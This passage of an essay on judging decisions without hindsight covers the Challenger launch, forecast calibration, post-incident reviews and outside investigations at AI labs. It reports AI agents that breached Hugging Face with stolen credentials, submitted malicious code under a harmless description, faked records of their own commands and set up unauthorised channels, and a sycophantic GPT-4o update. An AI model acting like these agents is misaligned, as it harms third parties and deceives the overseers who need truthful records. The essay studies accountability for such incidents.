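Outcomes are sometimes fair evidence of whether a decision was careless. *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the *Columbia Law Review*, criticises courts for having no consistent way of deciding when. Baron and Hershey's answer is that it depends on what the decision maker knew that the judge does not. Suppose half of all owners check a model carefully and face a 5% risk of a break-in, while the other half don't check and face a 20% risk. If a reviewer knows only that a break-in happened, the chance that the owner was careless rises from 50% to 80%. If a reliable record shows that the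 owner checked carefully and faced a 5% risk, the break-in is no further evidence of carelessness. Outsiders therefore have a good reason to judge a company by results if it keeps poor records.

### Remedies

Warnings about hindsight bias seem to do little. Fischhoff concludes in *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) that they have no discernible effect, and that helping people reconstruct past perspectives might work better. Conklin is more hopeful about jury instructions in *I Knew It All Along* (2022), so the question is still open.

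Better evidence supports asking people to explain how things could have turned out differently. Arkes and colleagues (1988) gave 194 neuropsychologists a patient's history. Among those who knew the diagnosis, fewer showed hindsight bias if they first wrote down one reason for each possible diagnosis. Asking for too many alternatives can increase the bias, as it did when Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002) had students list ten ways the Gurkha war could have ended differently. The students apparently found it hard to think of ten and so concluded that the real result had been almost inevitable.

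*Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012) describes the problem as an inability to recapture the uncertainty people felt before the event. A reviewer can't recapture it by effort alone, but can work from a file that records what caused it.

### How to make an as-of reconstruction

Such a file must include both signals and noise, as the historian Roberta Wohlstetter used those terms in *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962). A signal is evidence that points to a particular danger, and noise is the irrelevant or contradictory evidence around it. In September 1941 Japan asked its consulate in Honolulu to report the positions of warships in Pearl Harbor, area by area. After the attack in December, the message looked like a bombing plan. But the Americans who decoded it were also decoding Japanese requests for information about ships in other ports, including Manila and the Panama Canal. A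 reviewer who reads only the Honolulu message will think the warning was easier to recognize than it was.

An as-of reconstruction puts the noise back. Somebody other than the people who will judge the decision should assemble the file, in six steps:

1. **Fix the cut-off.** It is the moment when a particular person decided. If three people decided at different times, each has a separate cut-off.
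2. **Admit items by awareness time.** A document goes in only if the owner had learned of its contents by then. Later summaries stay out, even careful ones, because Meuer (2022) reports that hindsight bias also appears in written work such as Wikipedia articles.
3. **Restore the false alarms and competing concerns.** If the owner received a warning from a monitoring tool, the file needs the tool's other warnings from the preceding weeks, including those that came to nothing. It also needs the deadlines and other problems that occupied the owner that day.
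4. **Write down the options then open.** Each should appear with the cost and benefit that people expected at the time.
5. **Have the reviewers judge before they learn the outcome.** They write down the probability of harm under each option and which option they would have chosen. They sign and date these answers, then learn what happened.
6. **List separately what the owner could have learned by asking.** The list names who had the information, how long an answer would have taken and what reason the owner had to ask.

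The sixth list stays out of the main file so that the reviewers don't credit the owner with knowledge the owner never had. They separately judge any failure to ask.

A company is most likely to skip the third step. To judge OpenAI's on-call advice of 27 June, a reviewer would need to know how many similar alerts the staff had investigated that month and how many were harmless. The message board should have stood out among two alerts, but it might not have among 400. A reviewer can't get these numbers from OpenAI's published timeline because it contains only the events that turned out to matter.

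The fifth step is hard when the case is famous. The person preparing the file can change the names and the industry, or mix the decision with several similar ones that ended well. Including good outcomes also helps because, as Baron and Hershey observe, people rarely set up inquiries into policies that succeed, so lucky but careless decisions go unexamined. A company could look for such decisions by choosing some for review at random.

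### The night before the Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its two booster rockets that two rubber O-rings should have sealed. A reviewer judging the decision to launch has to set aside all of this except that the joint had O-rings, because the important conversation took place the evening before.

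Engineers at Morton Thiokol, the Utah company that built the boosters, held a conference call that evening with NASA managers in Alabama and Florida. The engineers expected the O-rings to be about 29°F (−2°C) at launch. Cold rubber is stiffer and takes longer to spring back into a gap. On the coldest earlier flight, at 53°F, gas had blown past the first ring in two joints. The engineers recommended waiting until the rings were at least 53°F.

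Their charts also contained evidence against their case. Gas had blown past the first ring on a flight at 75°F as well. A small-scale test at 30°F had shown no leak, and four motors fired on the ground with rings at 47°F to 52°F were not on the list of leaks. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, said the data did not support a limit of 53°F and asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. His colleague George Hardy said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice.

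Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer in private and took about thirty. Two of its engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, argued again for a delay. A senior manager, Jerald Mason, told the head of engineering, Robert Lund, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Mason and Lund, then decided to recommend the launch without polling the engineers. In the recommendation they sent NASA, they conceded that colder rings would be harder and slower to seal. They called the temperature data inconclusive, relied on the second ring if the first failed, and did not mention that anyone had objected.

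The people with final authority were not on the call. They were Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle programme, and Jesse Moore, the head of space flight at NASA headquarters.

| Information | Thiokol's engineers | Marshall's managers on the call | Aldrich and Moore |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first recommendation, against launching below 53°F | Wrote it | Heard it and received the charts | Did not know |
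| The engineers' opposition after Thiokol changed its advice | Knew | Heard Thiokol's representative in Florida, Allan McDonald, keep arguing for a delay | Did not know |
| Damage to O-rings on earlier flights | Knew in detail | Knew in detail | Unaware of the recent history, though their headquarters had received a briefing in August 1985 |
| How O-ring damage varied with temperature across all flights | Had no complete comparison | Had no complete comparison | Had no complete comparison |

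A reviewer therefore needs at least two files. Mulloy's would include the whole argument about temperature, as well as Thiokol's earlier tests of cold rubber, because he had heard about them on the call. Moore's would leave out that argument but include the flight's earlier postponements and the ice on the launch pad, which he and Aldrich discussed the next morning. Neither file would include the physicist Richard Feynman's demonstration with an O-ring in iced water, because it took place two weeks after the accident.

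### The O-ring data with and without the undamaged flights

The comparison missing from the table's last row is the best example of something people could have learned by asking. Engineers had recovered the boosters from 23 of the 24 earlier flights. Each pair of boosters had six joints of the kind that failed. On seven of those flights, heat or escaping gas had damaged the first ring in at least one joint.

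| Ring temperature on the seven damaged flights | 53°F | 57°F | 58°F | 63°F | 70°F | 70°F | 75°F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged first rings | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

These seven flights show no trend. The coldest and the warmest each had two damaged rings, which is roughly what the managers saw when they compared the flights at 53°F and 75°F.

The other 16 flights had no damage, and all of them launched at 66°F or warmer. All four flights below 65°F had damage, compared with three of the 19 above it. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones is 1 in 253. That figure makes the evidence look a little stronger than it is, because the 65°F dividing line was chosen after looking at the data.

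Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley (1989) avoided choosing a line by fitting a smooth curve to all 23 flights. Their estimate of the probability that any one first ring is damaged at temperature *t*, in degrees Fahrenheit, is

$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(5.085-0.1156\,t)}}$$

At 75°F this gives each ring about a 3% chance of damage, so damage to any of the six would be fairly unusual. At 31°F, the temperature they used for the launch, the chance is 82%, or about five damaged rings out of six. Damage to a first ring did not by itself destroy a shuttle, because the gas also had to get past the second. Allowing for this, they estimated that the chance of a catastrophic joint failure was at least 13% at 31°F, and that waiting for 60°F would have reduced it to about 2%.

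On these figures, Challenger had up to an 87% chance of avoiding this kind of failure. The launch would have been just as poor a decision if the shuttle had landed safely, because a short delay would have removed most of the risk.

The estimate depends on extending the curve 22 degrees below the coldest flight, and partly on hindsight. The data all existed before the launch, but the three statisticians knew which part had failed and which variable to plot. The engineers suspected temperature and had one evening to prepare. Robison, Boisjoly and colleagues (2002) say that the engineers did not have ring temperatures for all the earlier flights. Boisjoly had an interest in the answer, but if he is right, the full comparison should go on the list of things to ask for rather than in the engineers' file.

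A business school exercise called *Carter Racing*, by Jack Brittain and Sim Sitkin, follows the fifth and sixth steps closely. Students decide whether a motor racing team should compete on a cold day, given a history of engine failures that is the Challenger data in disguise. People who teach it report that most groups choose to race and few ask for the temperatures of the races without a failure. The exercise shows that the missing comparison is much less obvious to people who don't know the outcome. It can't show what Mulloy should have done, since students risk nothing and have no engineer pleading with them.

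### The Rogers Commission and Diane Vaughan

The presidential commission chaired by William Rogers reported in June 1986 that the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger was flawed. It found that the people who made the decision did not know that Thiokol had first advised against launching, or that its engineers still objected. The commission thought they would very probably not have launched if they had known all the facts. It also concluded that Thiokol's managers had changed their advice to accommodate a major customer.

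The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent years studying records and interviews for *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She expected to find that managers had broken safety rules under pressure, but came to believe that they had largely followed them. Each time engineers found a damaged O-ring, they analysed it, found a reason to accept the risk and treated that level of damage as normal on later flights. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. Some warnings were interspersed with flights that had no damage, some seemed unlikely to recur, and some became so frequent that they were routine. On the night before the launch, Mulloy did not think he had to report a concern that the contractor had formally withdrawn.

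The two accounts disagree most about what Moore would have done with the missing information. Vaughan's account suggests he might well have launched, because he would have received the same signed reasons that had satisfied Marshall. The August 1985 briefing supports her, since headquarters heard about the damage to the rings and flights continued. But that briefing did not include a contractor's written advice against a particular launch. Such advice was rare and easy to understand, and it would have given Moore a reason to ask who still disagreed. The Commission's account is therefore more persuasive about the final night, while Vaughan's is more persuasive about why experienced people had come to consider damaged rings acceptable.

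Vaughan's approach carries the opposite risk to hindsight, because a reviewer who reconstructs how each decision made sense to the people involved may end up excusing every decision. The fourth step, listing the options, helps to prevent this. Waiting for warmer weather was an option that evening. NASA had already delayed this flight several times, and Thiokol's own engineers had recommended waiting. Vaughan's explanation of why the managers rejected that option doesn't show that they were right to.

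### One bad outcome and many records

Nobody at NASA wrote down a probability of failure that night, so a reviewer cannot compare the managers' beliefs with later results. Suppose Larkfield has records of 20 releases, each stating a 5% risk of a confirmed break-in within three months, and one of the releases leads to a break-in. If every estimate was right, the expected number of releases with a break-in is one, and the chance of at least one is 64%.

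The release that went wrong is weak evidence against the risk estimate made for it. If a reviewer had been 90% sure that the risk was 5%, and otherwise thought it was 20%, the break-in would lower their confidence in the 5% estimate to 69%. That is a reason to look more closely at the estimate, but it is far from a refutation.

A reviewer needs many estimates from an owner to judge how good they are. Estimates are well calibrated if events given a 5% chance happen about 5% of the time, events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time, and so on. The Nixon forecasts were reasonably well calibrated except at the bottom of the scale, where 16% of the events given a 5% chance seemed to the students to have happened. Most of these surprises disappeared when Fischhoff and Beyth used the probabilities the students remembered giving. A reviewer who relies on owners' memories will therefore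 miss underestimates of unlikely events, the error that matters most for rare disasters.

The next table shows how many records a reviewer needs to find such an error. Every record states a 5% risk of a bad outcome. The reviewer raises an alarm when there would be less than a 5% chance of seeing that many bad outcomes if the estimates were correct.

| Records stating 5% | Bad outcomes needed for an alarm | Chance of an alarm if the true risk is 5% | If it is 10% | If it is 15% |
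|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 2% | 13% | 35% |
| 50 | 6 | 4% | 38% | 78% |
| 100 | 10 | 3% | 55% | 94% |
| 200 | 16 | 4% | 86% | More than 99% |

With 20 records, an owner who understates the risk by a factor of three will usually go undetected. Fifty records would probably be enough to detect that owner, but detecting one who is wrong by a factor of two takes closer to 200. A company that releases four models a year would need 50 years to collect that many.

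A developer can find out sooner how reliable its forecasts are by recording forecasts about smaller matters that resolve within weeks, such as whether a repair will pass its first test or whether outside testers will find a serious flaw. Ten such forecasts in each record would give 200 after 20 releases. Someone who forecasts these well may still forecast break-ins badly, but if events that an owner gives a 5% chance keep happening 15% of the time, reviewers should no longer assume that the owner's other forecasts were reasonable.

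The table assumes that the outcomes are independent. If one flaw in Larkfield's safeguards leads to break-ins at four releases, the reviewer should count it as one mistake. Pauses need separate treatment because no one can check a forecast of what would have happened if the company had released the model. An owner who pauses the riskiest models will therefore be scored only on the safer ones.

The same records can eventually show whether Calder or Essery is the better judge. A simple way to score a forecast is to square the gap between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If there is no break-in, Calder's 3% scores 0.0009 and Essery's 8% scores 0.0064. If there is one, Calder scores 0.9409 and Essery scores 0.8464. If they kept giving the same estimates for similar releases, Essery would have the better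 average if break-ins followed more than 5.5% of them.

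## Post-incident reviews: who investigates, and with what access

It would take years of releases to show whether Calder or Essery is the better forecaster. After a serious incident, people want an explanation within weeks. They usually get it from a post-incident review, which is an organised inquiry into what happened, why, and what should change.

A review may aim to help an organisation learn, to assign responsibility, or to inform the public, and each aim requires different facts. On 27 June, for example, OpenAI's on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop a test run. To learn from that advice, a reviewer needs to know how the alert looked to the staff and why continuing seemed reasonable, but does not need their names. To assign responsibility, the reviewer has to find out who could have stopped the run and what the staff told that person. The public mostly wants to know whether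 the company had a warning and what it did about it. The aims also conflict, because an engineer who expects to be punished for being frank will disclose less.

### Reviews without blame in software and aviation

In 2012 John Allspaw, who ran technical operations at the online marketplace Etsy, described "blameless" post-mortems, in which engineers whose actions had contributed to a failure explained, without fear of punishment, what they did and when, what they saw, and what they had expected and assumed. Google's book *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016) helped spread the practice. If an engineer types a command that deletes the wrong database, a blameless review looks for the missing safeguard, because dismissing the engineer would leave the command just as dangerous for the next person.

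Allspaw's questions would also produce much of what a reviewer needs for an as-of reconstruction. But Google's book recommends that the people writing a review assume everyone meant well and did the right thing with the information they had. This assumption encourages people to talk, but someone reviewing a decision is trying to find out whether they did do the right thing with that information.

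Aviation assigns the aims to different bodies. Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty that governs international civil aviation, makes preventing accidents the sole objective of an investigation and rules out apportioning blame or liability. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates but cannot fine anyone. The Federal Aviation Administration can penalise pilots and airlines, and courts award damages. Plaintiffs may not use the NTSB's conclusions in a damages suit, but they may use the facts its investigators collected.

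The NTSB can subpoena records and witnesses. Manufacturers and airlines lend it specialists, who work under its direction, but it bars their lawyers and insurers from the investigation team and writes the conclusions itself.

In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. Boeing factory workers had removed the panel four months earlier and put it back without its four bolts. Boeing had no record of the removal and had recorded over the security video. In March the chair of the National Transportation Safety Board, Jennifer Homendy, complained to senators that Boeing had not given her investigators the names of the team that worked on such panels. She later told her staff to protect those workers' identities because she feared that publicity would stop them talking. In 2025 the board found that the probable cause was Boeing's failure to give its factory staff adequate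 training, guidance and oversight. Investigators can therefore trace an accident to management without assigning blame, provided they can insist on getting evidence.

### Can a blameless review shield the people who decided?

The engineer operating the system is usually junior, so a blameless review mostly protects people with little power. But an executive decides to release a model, and blameless language can hide what that executive did. "The process did not surface the concern" might mean that the executive never received a warning, or that they read one and overruled it. Executives also tend to commission the review and decide what it covers.

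Defenders of blameless reviews say they were never meant to excuse everything. Many safety specialists prefer the term "just culture" for an approach that protects people who make honest mistakes but not those who act recklessly. Someone then has to decide whether the conduct was reckless, and in a company that person is often a colleague of the executive under review.

The objection seems right about decision owners but wrong about most other staff. A decision owner has agreed to answer for the decision, so asking them to do so does not make them a scapegoat, but an on-call engineer who misjudged an alert at night made no such agreement. A company could run two reviews, a blameless one focused on repairs and another that reports to the board on what the owner knew and chose. The board's reviewers would have to conduct their own interviews, because if they reused what engineers had said under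 a promise of protection, engineers would say less in later reviews.

### OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update

OpenAI has published one review that examines a release decision, a post of 2 May 2025 called *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. On 24 and 25 April, OpenAI had given ChatGPT users an updated version of GPT-4o. The update was sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

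OpenAI's automated tests had generally given good results, and the small share of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers, who try a model by hand before release, had said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though according to the company they were more concerned about tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged such behaviour.

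OpenAI then had to decide whether to release the update, given that the numbers were favourable but a few people were uneasy. It released the update because users had responded well, and later wrote that this was "the wrong call". Its early explanation was that several changes that had each looked helpful alone had combined badly. One of them trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

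This account is candid and separates what the company knew before the release from what it learned afterwards. The decision looks worse in hindsight than it did on 24 April, since the testers' vague unease was a fairly weak reason to hold back a product with good results. The earlier failure to test for a risk that staff already knew about is harder to defend. But OpenAI names nobody, and it does not say who weighed the testers' remarks, whether that person read them in full or in summary, or whether anyone argued for delay.

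The New York Times reported in November 2025 that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had found the update too eager to validate users. Three employees told the newspaper that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the update's sycophancy. OpenAI's statement that hands-on testing had not flagged the problem could still be literally true if nobody copied the discussion into the test results. The dated messages would show whether the decision owner had seen the discussion.

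OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a release even when its metrics looked good. In August 2025 it published sycophancy results for GPT-5, whose main model scored 0.052, against 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o (lower is better). Its cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra, partly over dishonesty towards users, also fits the promise. These changes affect what decision makers will see next time, but they do not commit OpenAI to recording who decides.

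### METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI let in three outside investigators, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra from METR and Ryan Greenblatt from Redwood Research. Both organizations are nonprofits that study the risks of advanced AI. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) sets out the investigators' terms and findings.

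| | GPT-4o update | Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|---|
| Author | OpenAI, which made the decision | Three outside researchers |
| Dates covered | From the tests before release to the withdrawal in late April 2025 | 26 June to 13 July 2026, set by OpenAI, with nearly all the evidence from 7 July onwards |
| Evidence seen | Whatever the company held, though it published none of the underlying results | About 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, over 70,000 messages and files, and conversations with nine OpenAI researchers |
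| Power to redact | Complete, since OpenAI wrote the account | OpenAI could remove anything non-public except the general scope and terms |
| Were human decisions examined? | Yes, the decision to release, but without names | No |

OpenAI examined its own decision without the outside researchers. OpenAI and the researchers agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the ExploitGym test had encouraged them. OpenAI had asked for the last question. The scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its planned repairs and its investigation process.

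The choice of questions mattered more here than the choice of dates. The period OpenAI set includes both the advice of 27 June and the restart of 7 July, so the dates did not stop the researchers from looking into either. Wijk and colleagues record that on 7 July "OpenAI gave approval to restart experiments", but they do not explain who gave it or why. They give an almost hour-by-hour account of the agent that set up the main message board, from its discovery that its task was impossible to its first request for help, but no comparable account of the person who let the tests resume.

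According to one footnote, several OpenAI researchers told the team that the models had tended to create unauthorised message boards since at least May. The footnote does not state when the researchers learned this. If they knew before 7 July, the person who approved the restart could have found out by asking them.

### Six days and a growing set of transcripts

The researchers were to spend two days at OpenAI's offices from the evening of 29 July. OpenAI invited them back for 5 and 6 August and again for 15 and 16 August. They could not use the internal model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI said it had also closed that model to its own researchers.

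The investigators began with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, and soon had about 285. On their second visit they checked how much was missing. They drew 100 random messages from the agents' board, found that 15 concerned the attack, and searched the transcripts for the agents that had written those 15. They found only three. That is 20%, but with such a small sample the true share could have been anywhere from 4% to 48%. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages, found 25%, and estimated after allowing for misses that the set held roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts chosen by a simple search, some of which the investigators already had. On the last visit the investigators traced 93 of 100 sampled messages to the exact action that had produced them.

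OpenAI deserves credit for confirming that its first selection was inadequate and for supplying a better one. The sequence also shows how much a short review can miss. The team learned only on the third visit that agents had successfully faked records of their own commands, which an earlier search for deception had not found. If the review had ended after the two days first planned, the report would have omitted that finding and its readers would not have known.

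Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads), so the researchers had AI agents do most of the reading. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had accounted for about 5% of the attack. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description, and the model's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. Wijk called the analysis "very credulous" in *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, a New York Times article republished by The Indian Express. He and his colleagues expect that some errors remain.

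OpenAI limited the public version to 30 directly quoted passages from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version. It also commented on drafts, and the team corrected errors and changed some of the emphasis and tone. According to a statement at the front, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where noted in the text.

### Objections to the terms, and why METR accepted them

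Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, told the Times that the investigation covered only a small part of what happened and "arguably not even the most important parts". He would have prioritized the agents' compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, which continued after 13 July. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, worked at OpenAI until 2021. She pointed out that outside inspectors already examine nuclear and aircraft systems whose makers also have trade secrets. OpenAI replied that the collaboration set an important precedent and that it would use what it learned to better support future investigations.

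OpenAI's technical report covers the two months that the outsiders could not, but they did not see it before publication or check its claims. Its account of late May, 27 June and the week after the attack therefore rests on the company's word. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's admission that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. That wording concedes very little, because almost any signal could have triggered a response.

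METR explained in a footnote why it accepted the terms. Its work depends on good relations with AI companies, and it did not want to discourage them from inviting outsiders in after the next serious incident. Wijk and colleagues say these concerns influenced their judgment during drafting and redaction, though they stand by their substantive conclusions. They took no payment from OpenAI but used about $400,000 worth of its computing for free. METR says it is funded by donations, and companies also give it access and computing for its research. METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a study of models that several companies use internally, contains a similar admission.

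The argument is reasonable as long as reviews are voluntary. OpenAI could have invited nobody, and the public would then know far less about the agents. But the argument also implies that a reviewer who hopes to be invited again has an incentive to avoid whatever the company least wants examined. Companies are probably especially reluctant to face questions about what particular managers knew, more so when lawsuits are likely. The NTSB doesn't face this choice because it doesn't need Boeing's invitation to investigate.

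### METR's proposal for independent investigations

METR had published a more ambitious plan on 28 July, the day before it agreed terms with OpenAI. Under the plan, described in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, AI companies would log every case in which an agent clearly acted against its developer's or user's intentions. Independent researchers would lead thorough investigations of the worst cases, or at least review them in depth.

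Investigators would first determine which models were involved in the misbehaviour, which safeguards were on, whether the agents deceived anyone, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. They would then look for the cause in the models' training and assess whether the company's planned remedies would deal with it. For this they would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. Ideally they would also retrain models without certain data to see whether the behaviour went away. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, with a narrower one first to establish basic facts.

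In August its staff got transcripts and interviews but could not run the main model or investigate how training had produced the behaviour. They also had no mandate to ask whether the incident was part of a wider pattern.

Even if carried out in full, the plan would explain only part of the breach. The "root cause" the plan is meant to find is whatever made the agents inclined to cheat. But the breach also happened because people ran those agents without the monitors that covered much of OpenAI's training, and because somebody approved the restart. An investigator could identify the exact training run that taught the agents to cheat and still not know why either decision seemed acceptable. The plan already includes staff interviews, so investigators could easily add questions about both decisions.

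### Access since the breach

Developers have since offered some evaluators much more access. In October Anthropic gave six METR employees company computers, office space and access close to that of its own risk assessment staff. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report, says that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public. METR cannot see customer data, model architecture or legally privileged documents. The exclusion of privileged documents could matter a great deal after an incident if lawyers run the company's own inquiry.

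Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wants to be publicly accountable for decisions whose evidence it cannot fully publish. The first results are in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold by then. This is close to a review of a past decision, because METR used private evidence to test Anthropic's judgment as of a particular date, and partly disagreed.

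Outsiders can check only some of the reasoning behind such a judgment. METR published a wider study the same day, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic removed from it most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was free to report the removal, and it listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They will study models and safeguards, not past incidents, but the terms suggest what OpenAI might accept in a review of one. It will choose which employees Apollo may speak to, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The magazine argues that assessors who depend on OpenAI's approval for so much are not independent. (Its parent organisation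 is suing OpenAI over copyright.)

Another of Apollo's terms would be a serious obstacle to reviewing a decision. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz quotes Apollo's statement that it cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer said she had warned a director in May, and her word was the only evidence, OpenAI would decide whether Apollo could publish her account. The rule does guard against publishing one person's mistake as fact. Apollo may also disclose that OpenAI declined to attest, and explain how that limits its conclusions. A fairer rule would let the reviewer publish the engineer's account as an uncorroborated claim, alongside the director's answer.

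### What a review of a decision needs

A reviewer examining the restart of 7 July would need four kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | What to ask OpenAI for | What it could settle |
|---|---|---|
| Information set | The exact version of every document the approver had received by the moment of approval | Whether the summary of the repairs mentioned that agents had been sending each other messages |
| Interviews | Separate, private conversations with the approver, whoever requested the restart, and the staff who investigated the 27 June alert | What the approver understood, and whether anyone objected aloud |
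| Message records | Everything staff wrote about Artifactory or the restart from late May to 7 July, including drafts | How far the June finding travelled, and who had it last |
| Earlier decision records | The reasons for the June advice, and the records of earlier restarts after security faults | Whether the approver applied the usual standard or a looser one |

The file has to start well before the decision. If it began on 7 July, it would contain the approval and almost nothing that should have influenced it.

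Messages seldom show what people made of a warning, and hindsight affects their memories, so the reviewer should first ask the approver for an account from memory, then go through the messages with them and note where the two differ. METR asked in October for staff interviews to be private. Privacy matters even more when the subject is a manager's decision, because an engineer is unlikely to say that a director ignored her if the director's deputy is in the room.

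The reviewer also needs to know whether the company has handed over everything relevant, and METR's sampling check works for people's messages too. Someone who did not assemble the file draws 100 random messages about the restart from the company's mail and chat servers, and the reviewer looks for each one in the file. If all 100 are there, the file is probably missing less than 3% of such messages. If 20 are missing, the reviewer can ask who left them out and what they have in common. The check cannot find messages already deleted from the servers.

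If the company refuses a request, the reviewer should be free to publish the request and the refusal. The reviewer could write, for example, "OpenAI did not provide the name of the person who approved the restart," so that readers at least know which question remains open.

None of this would take as long as studying the agents, which produced more than a thousand transcripts, most of them far too long for a person to read. The approval of the restart probably involved a handful of people and at most a few hundred messages, which one reviewer could read in a couple of days without using an AI.

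## Records kept by a small group over many years

One person can read a few hundred messages in a couple of days, but only if the messages still exist and somebody can explain them. Suppose nobody questions Larkfield's release of Wren 3 until 2037. Ruth Calder and Tom Essery may both have left by then, and a reviewer will depend on what a handful of colleagues wrote down, kept and can still open. Five things can go wrong in the meantime:

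- The same few people make the decision, write the record and keep it, so nobody else's account can expose a mistake or a lie.
- They don't write down what all of them already know, such as whose warnings everyone discounted.
- They leave the company and take that knowledge with them.
- They lose the keys to encrypted files, or no working program can read the files any more.
- Because the record is secret, nobody outside the group can notice that part of it is missing.

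### OpenAI's board in 2022 and 2023

In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, alleging that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". He returned within days. People who sat on that board or worked under him have since made specific claims about what he told them, and outsiders have to rely mostly on those people's memories.

One dispute concerns what OpenAI's board knew before ChatGPT launched on 30 November 2022. Helen Toner, a director at the time, testified that the board learned of the launch on social media, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). She was testifying in a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, over the company's move away from its nonprofit origins. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman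 sowed 'chaos'* (2026) quotes another former director, Shivon Zilis, as testifying that the board "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication". The quoted words don't show whether directors complained after the launch, which would fit Toner's account, or before it, which would mean that some of them knew it was coming.

"The board" is also too broad a term here. It had nine members when ChatGPT launched. Three of them (Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever) worked at OpenAI and presumably knew, so the dispute is about the other six.

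Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after the dismissal, replied to Toner in *The Economist* in May 2024. They wrote that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project, using a model that had already been available for more than eight months. This may explain why nobody thought the launch was worth raising with the directors, but it does not contradict her account.

Another dispute concerns an internal safety board that reviewed new models before release. In *The Optimist* (2025), a biography of Altman, Keach Hagey writes that Altman told directors in the winter of 2022 that the safety board had approved three additions to GPT-4. Toner asked for proof and found that it had approved only one. If Hagey is right, Toner could check the claim because the safety board had a record that Altman had not written.

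Mira Murati described a different episode under oath. She said that when she was chief technology officer, Altman told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass the safety board. When a lawyer asked whether he had been telling the truth, she said "no" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff*). Musk's lawyer contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review. An expert witness said that no board could accept such conduct, but, as Piedmont Exedra reports, he was assuming the lawyer would prove the facts.

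| Claim | Where it stands | Record that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Directors outside the company did not know that ChatGPT was about to launch | Toner's sworn evidence, with some support from Zilis. Taylor and Summers played down the launch but did not deny the claim. | Board papers and messages from before 30 November 2022 |
| Altman told directors that the safety board had approved three GPT-4 features when it had approved one | A journalist's account. Altman has said that he disagrees with Toner's recollection of events in general. | The safety board's dated approvals and the minutes of the directors' meeting |
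| Altman wrongly told Murati that lawyers had cleared a model to bypass the safety board | Murati's sworn evidence | The lawyers' written advice, or a message in which they denied giving it |
| OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review | A contention by Musk's lawyer | The safety board's file on GPT-4 Turbo |

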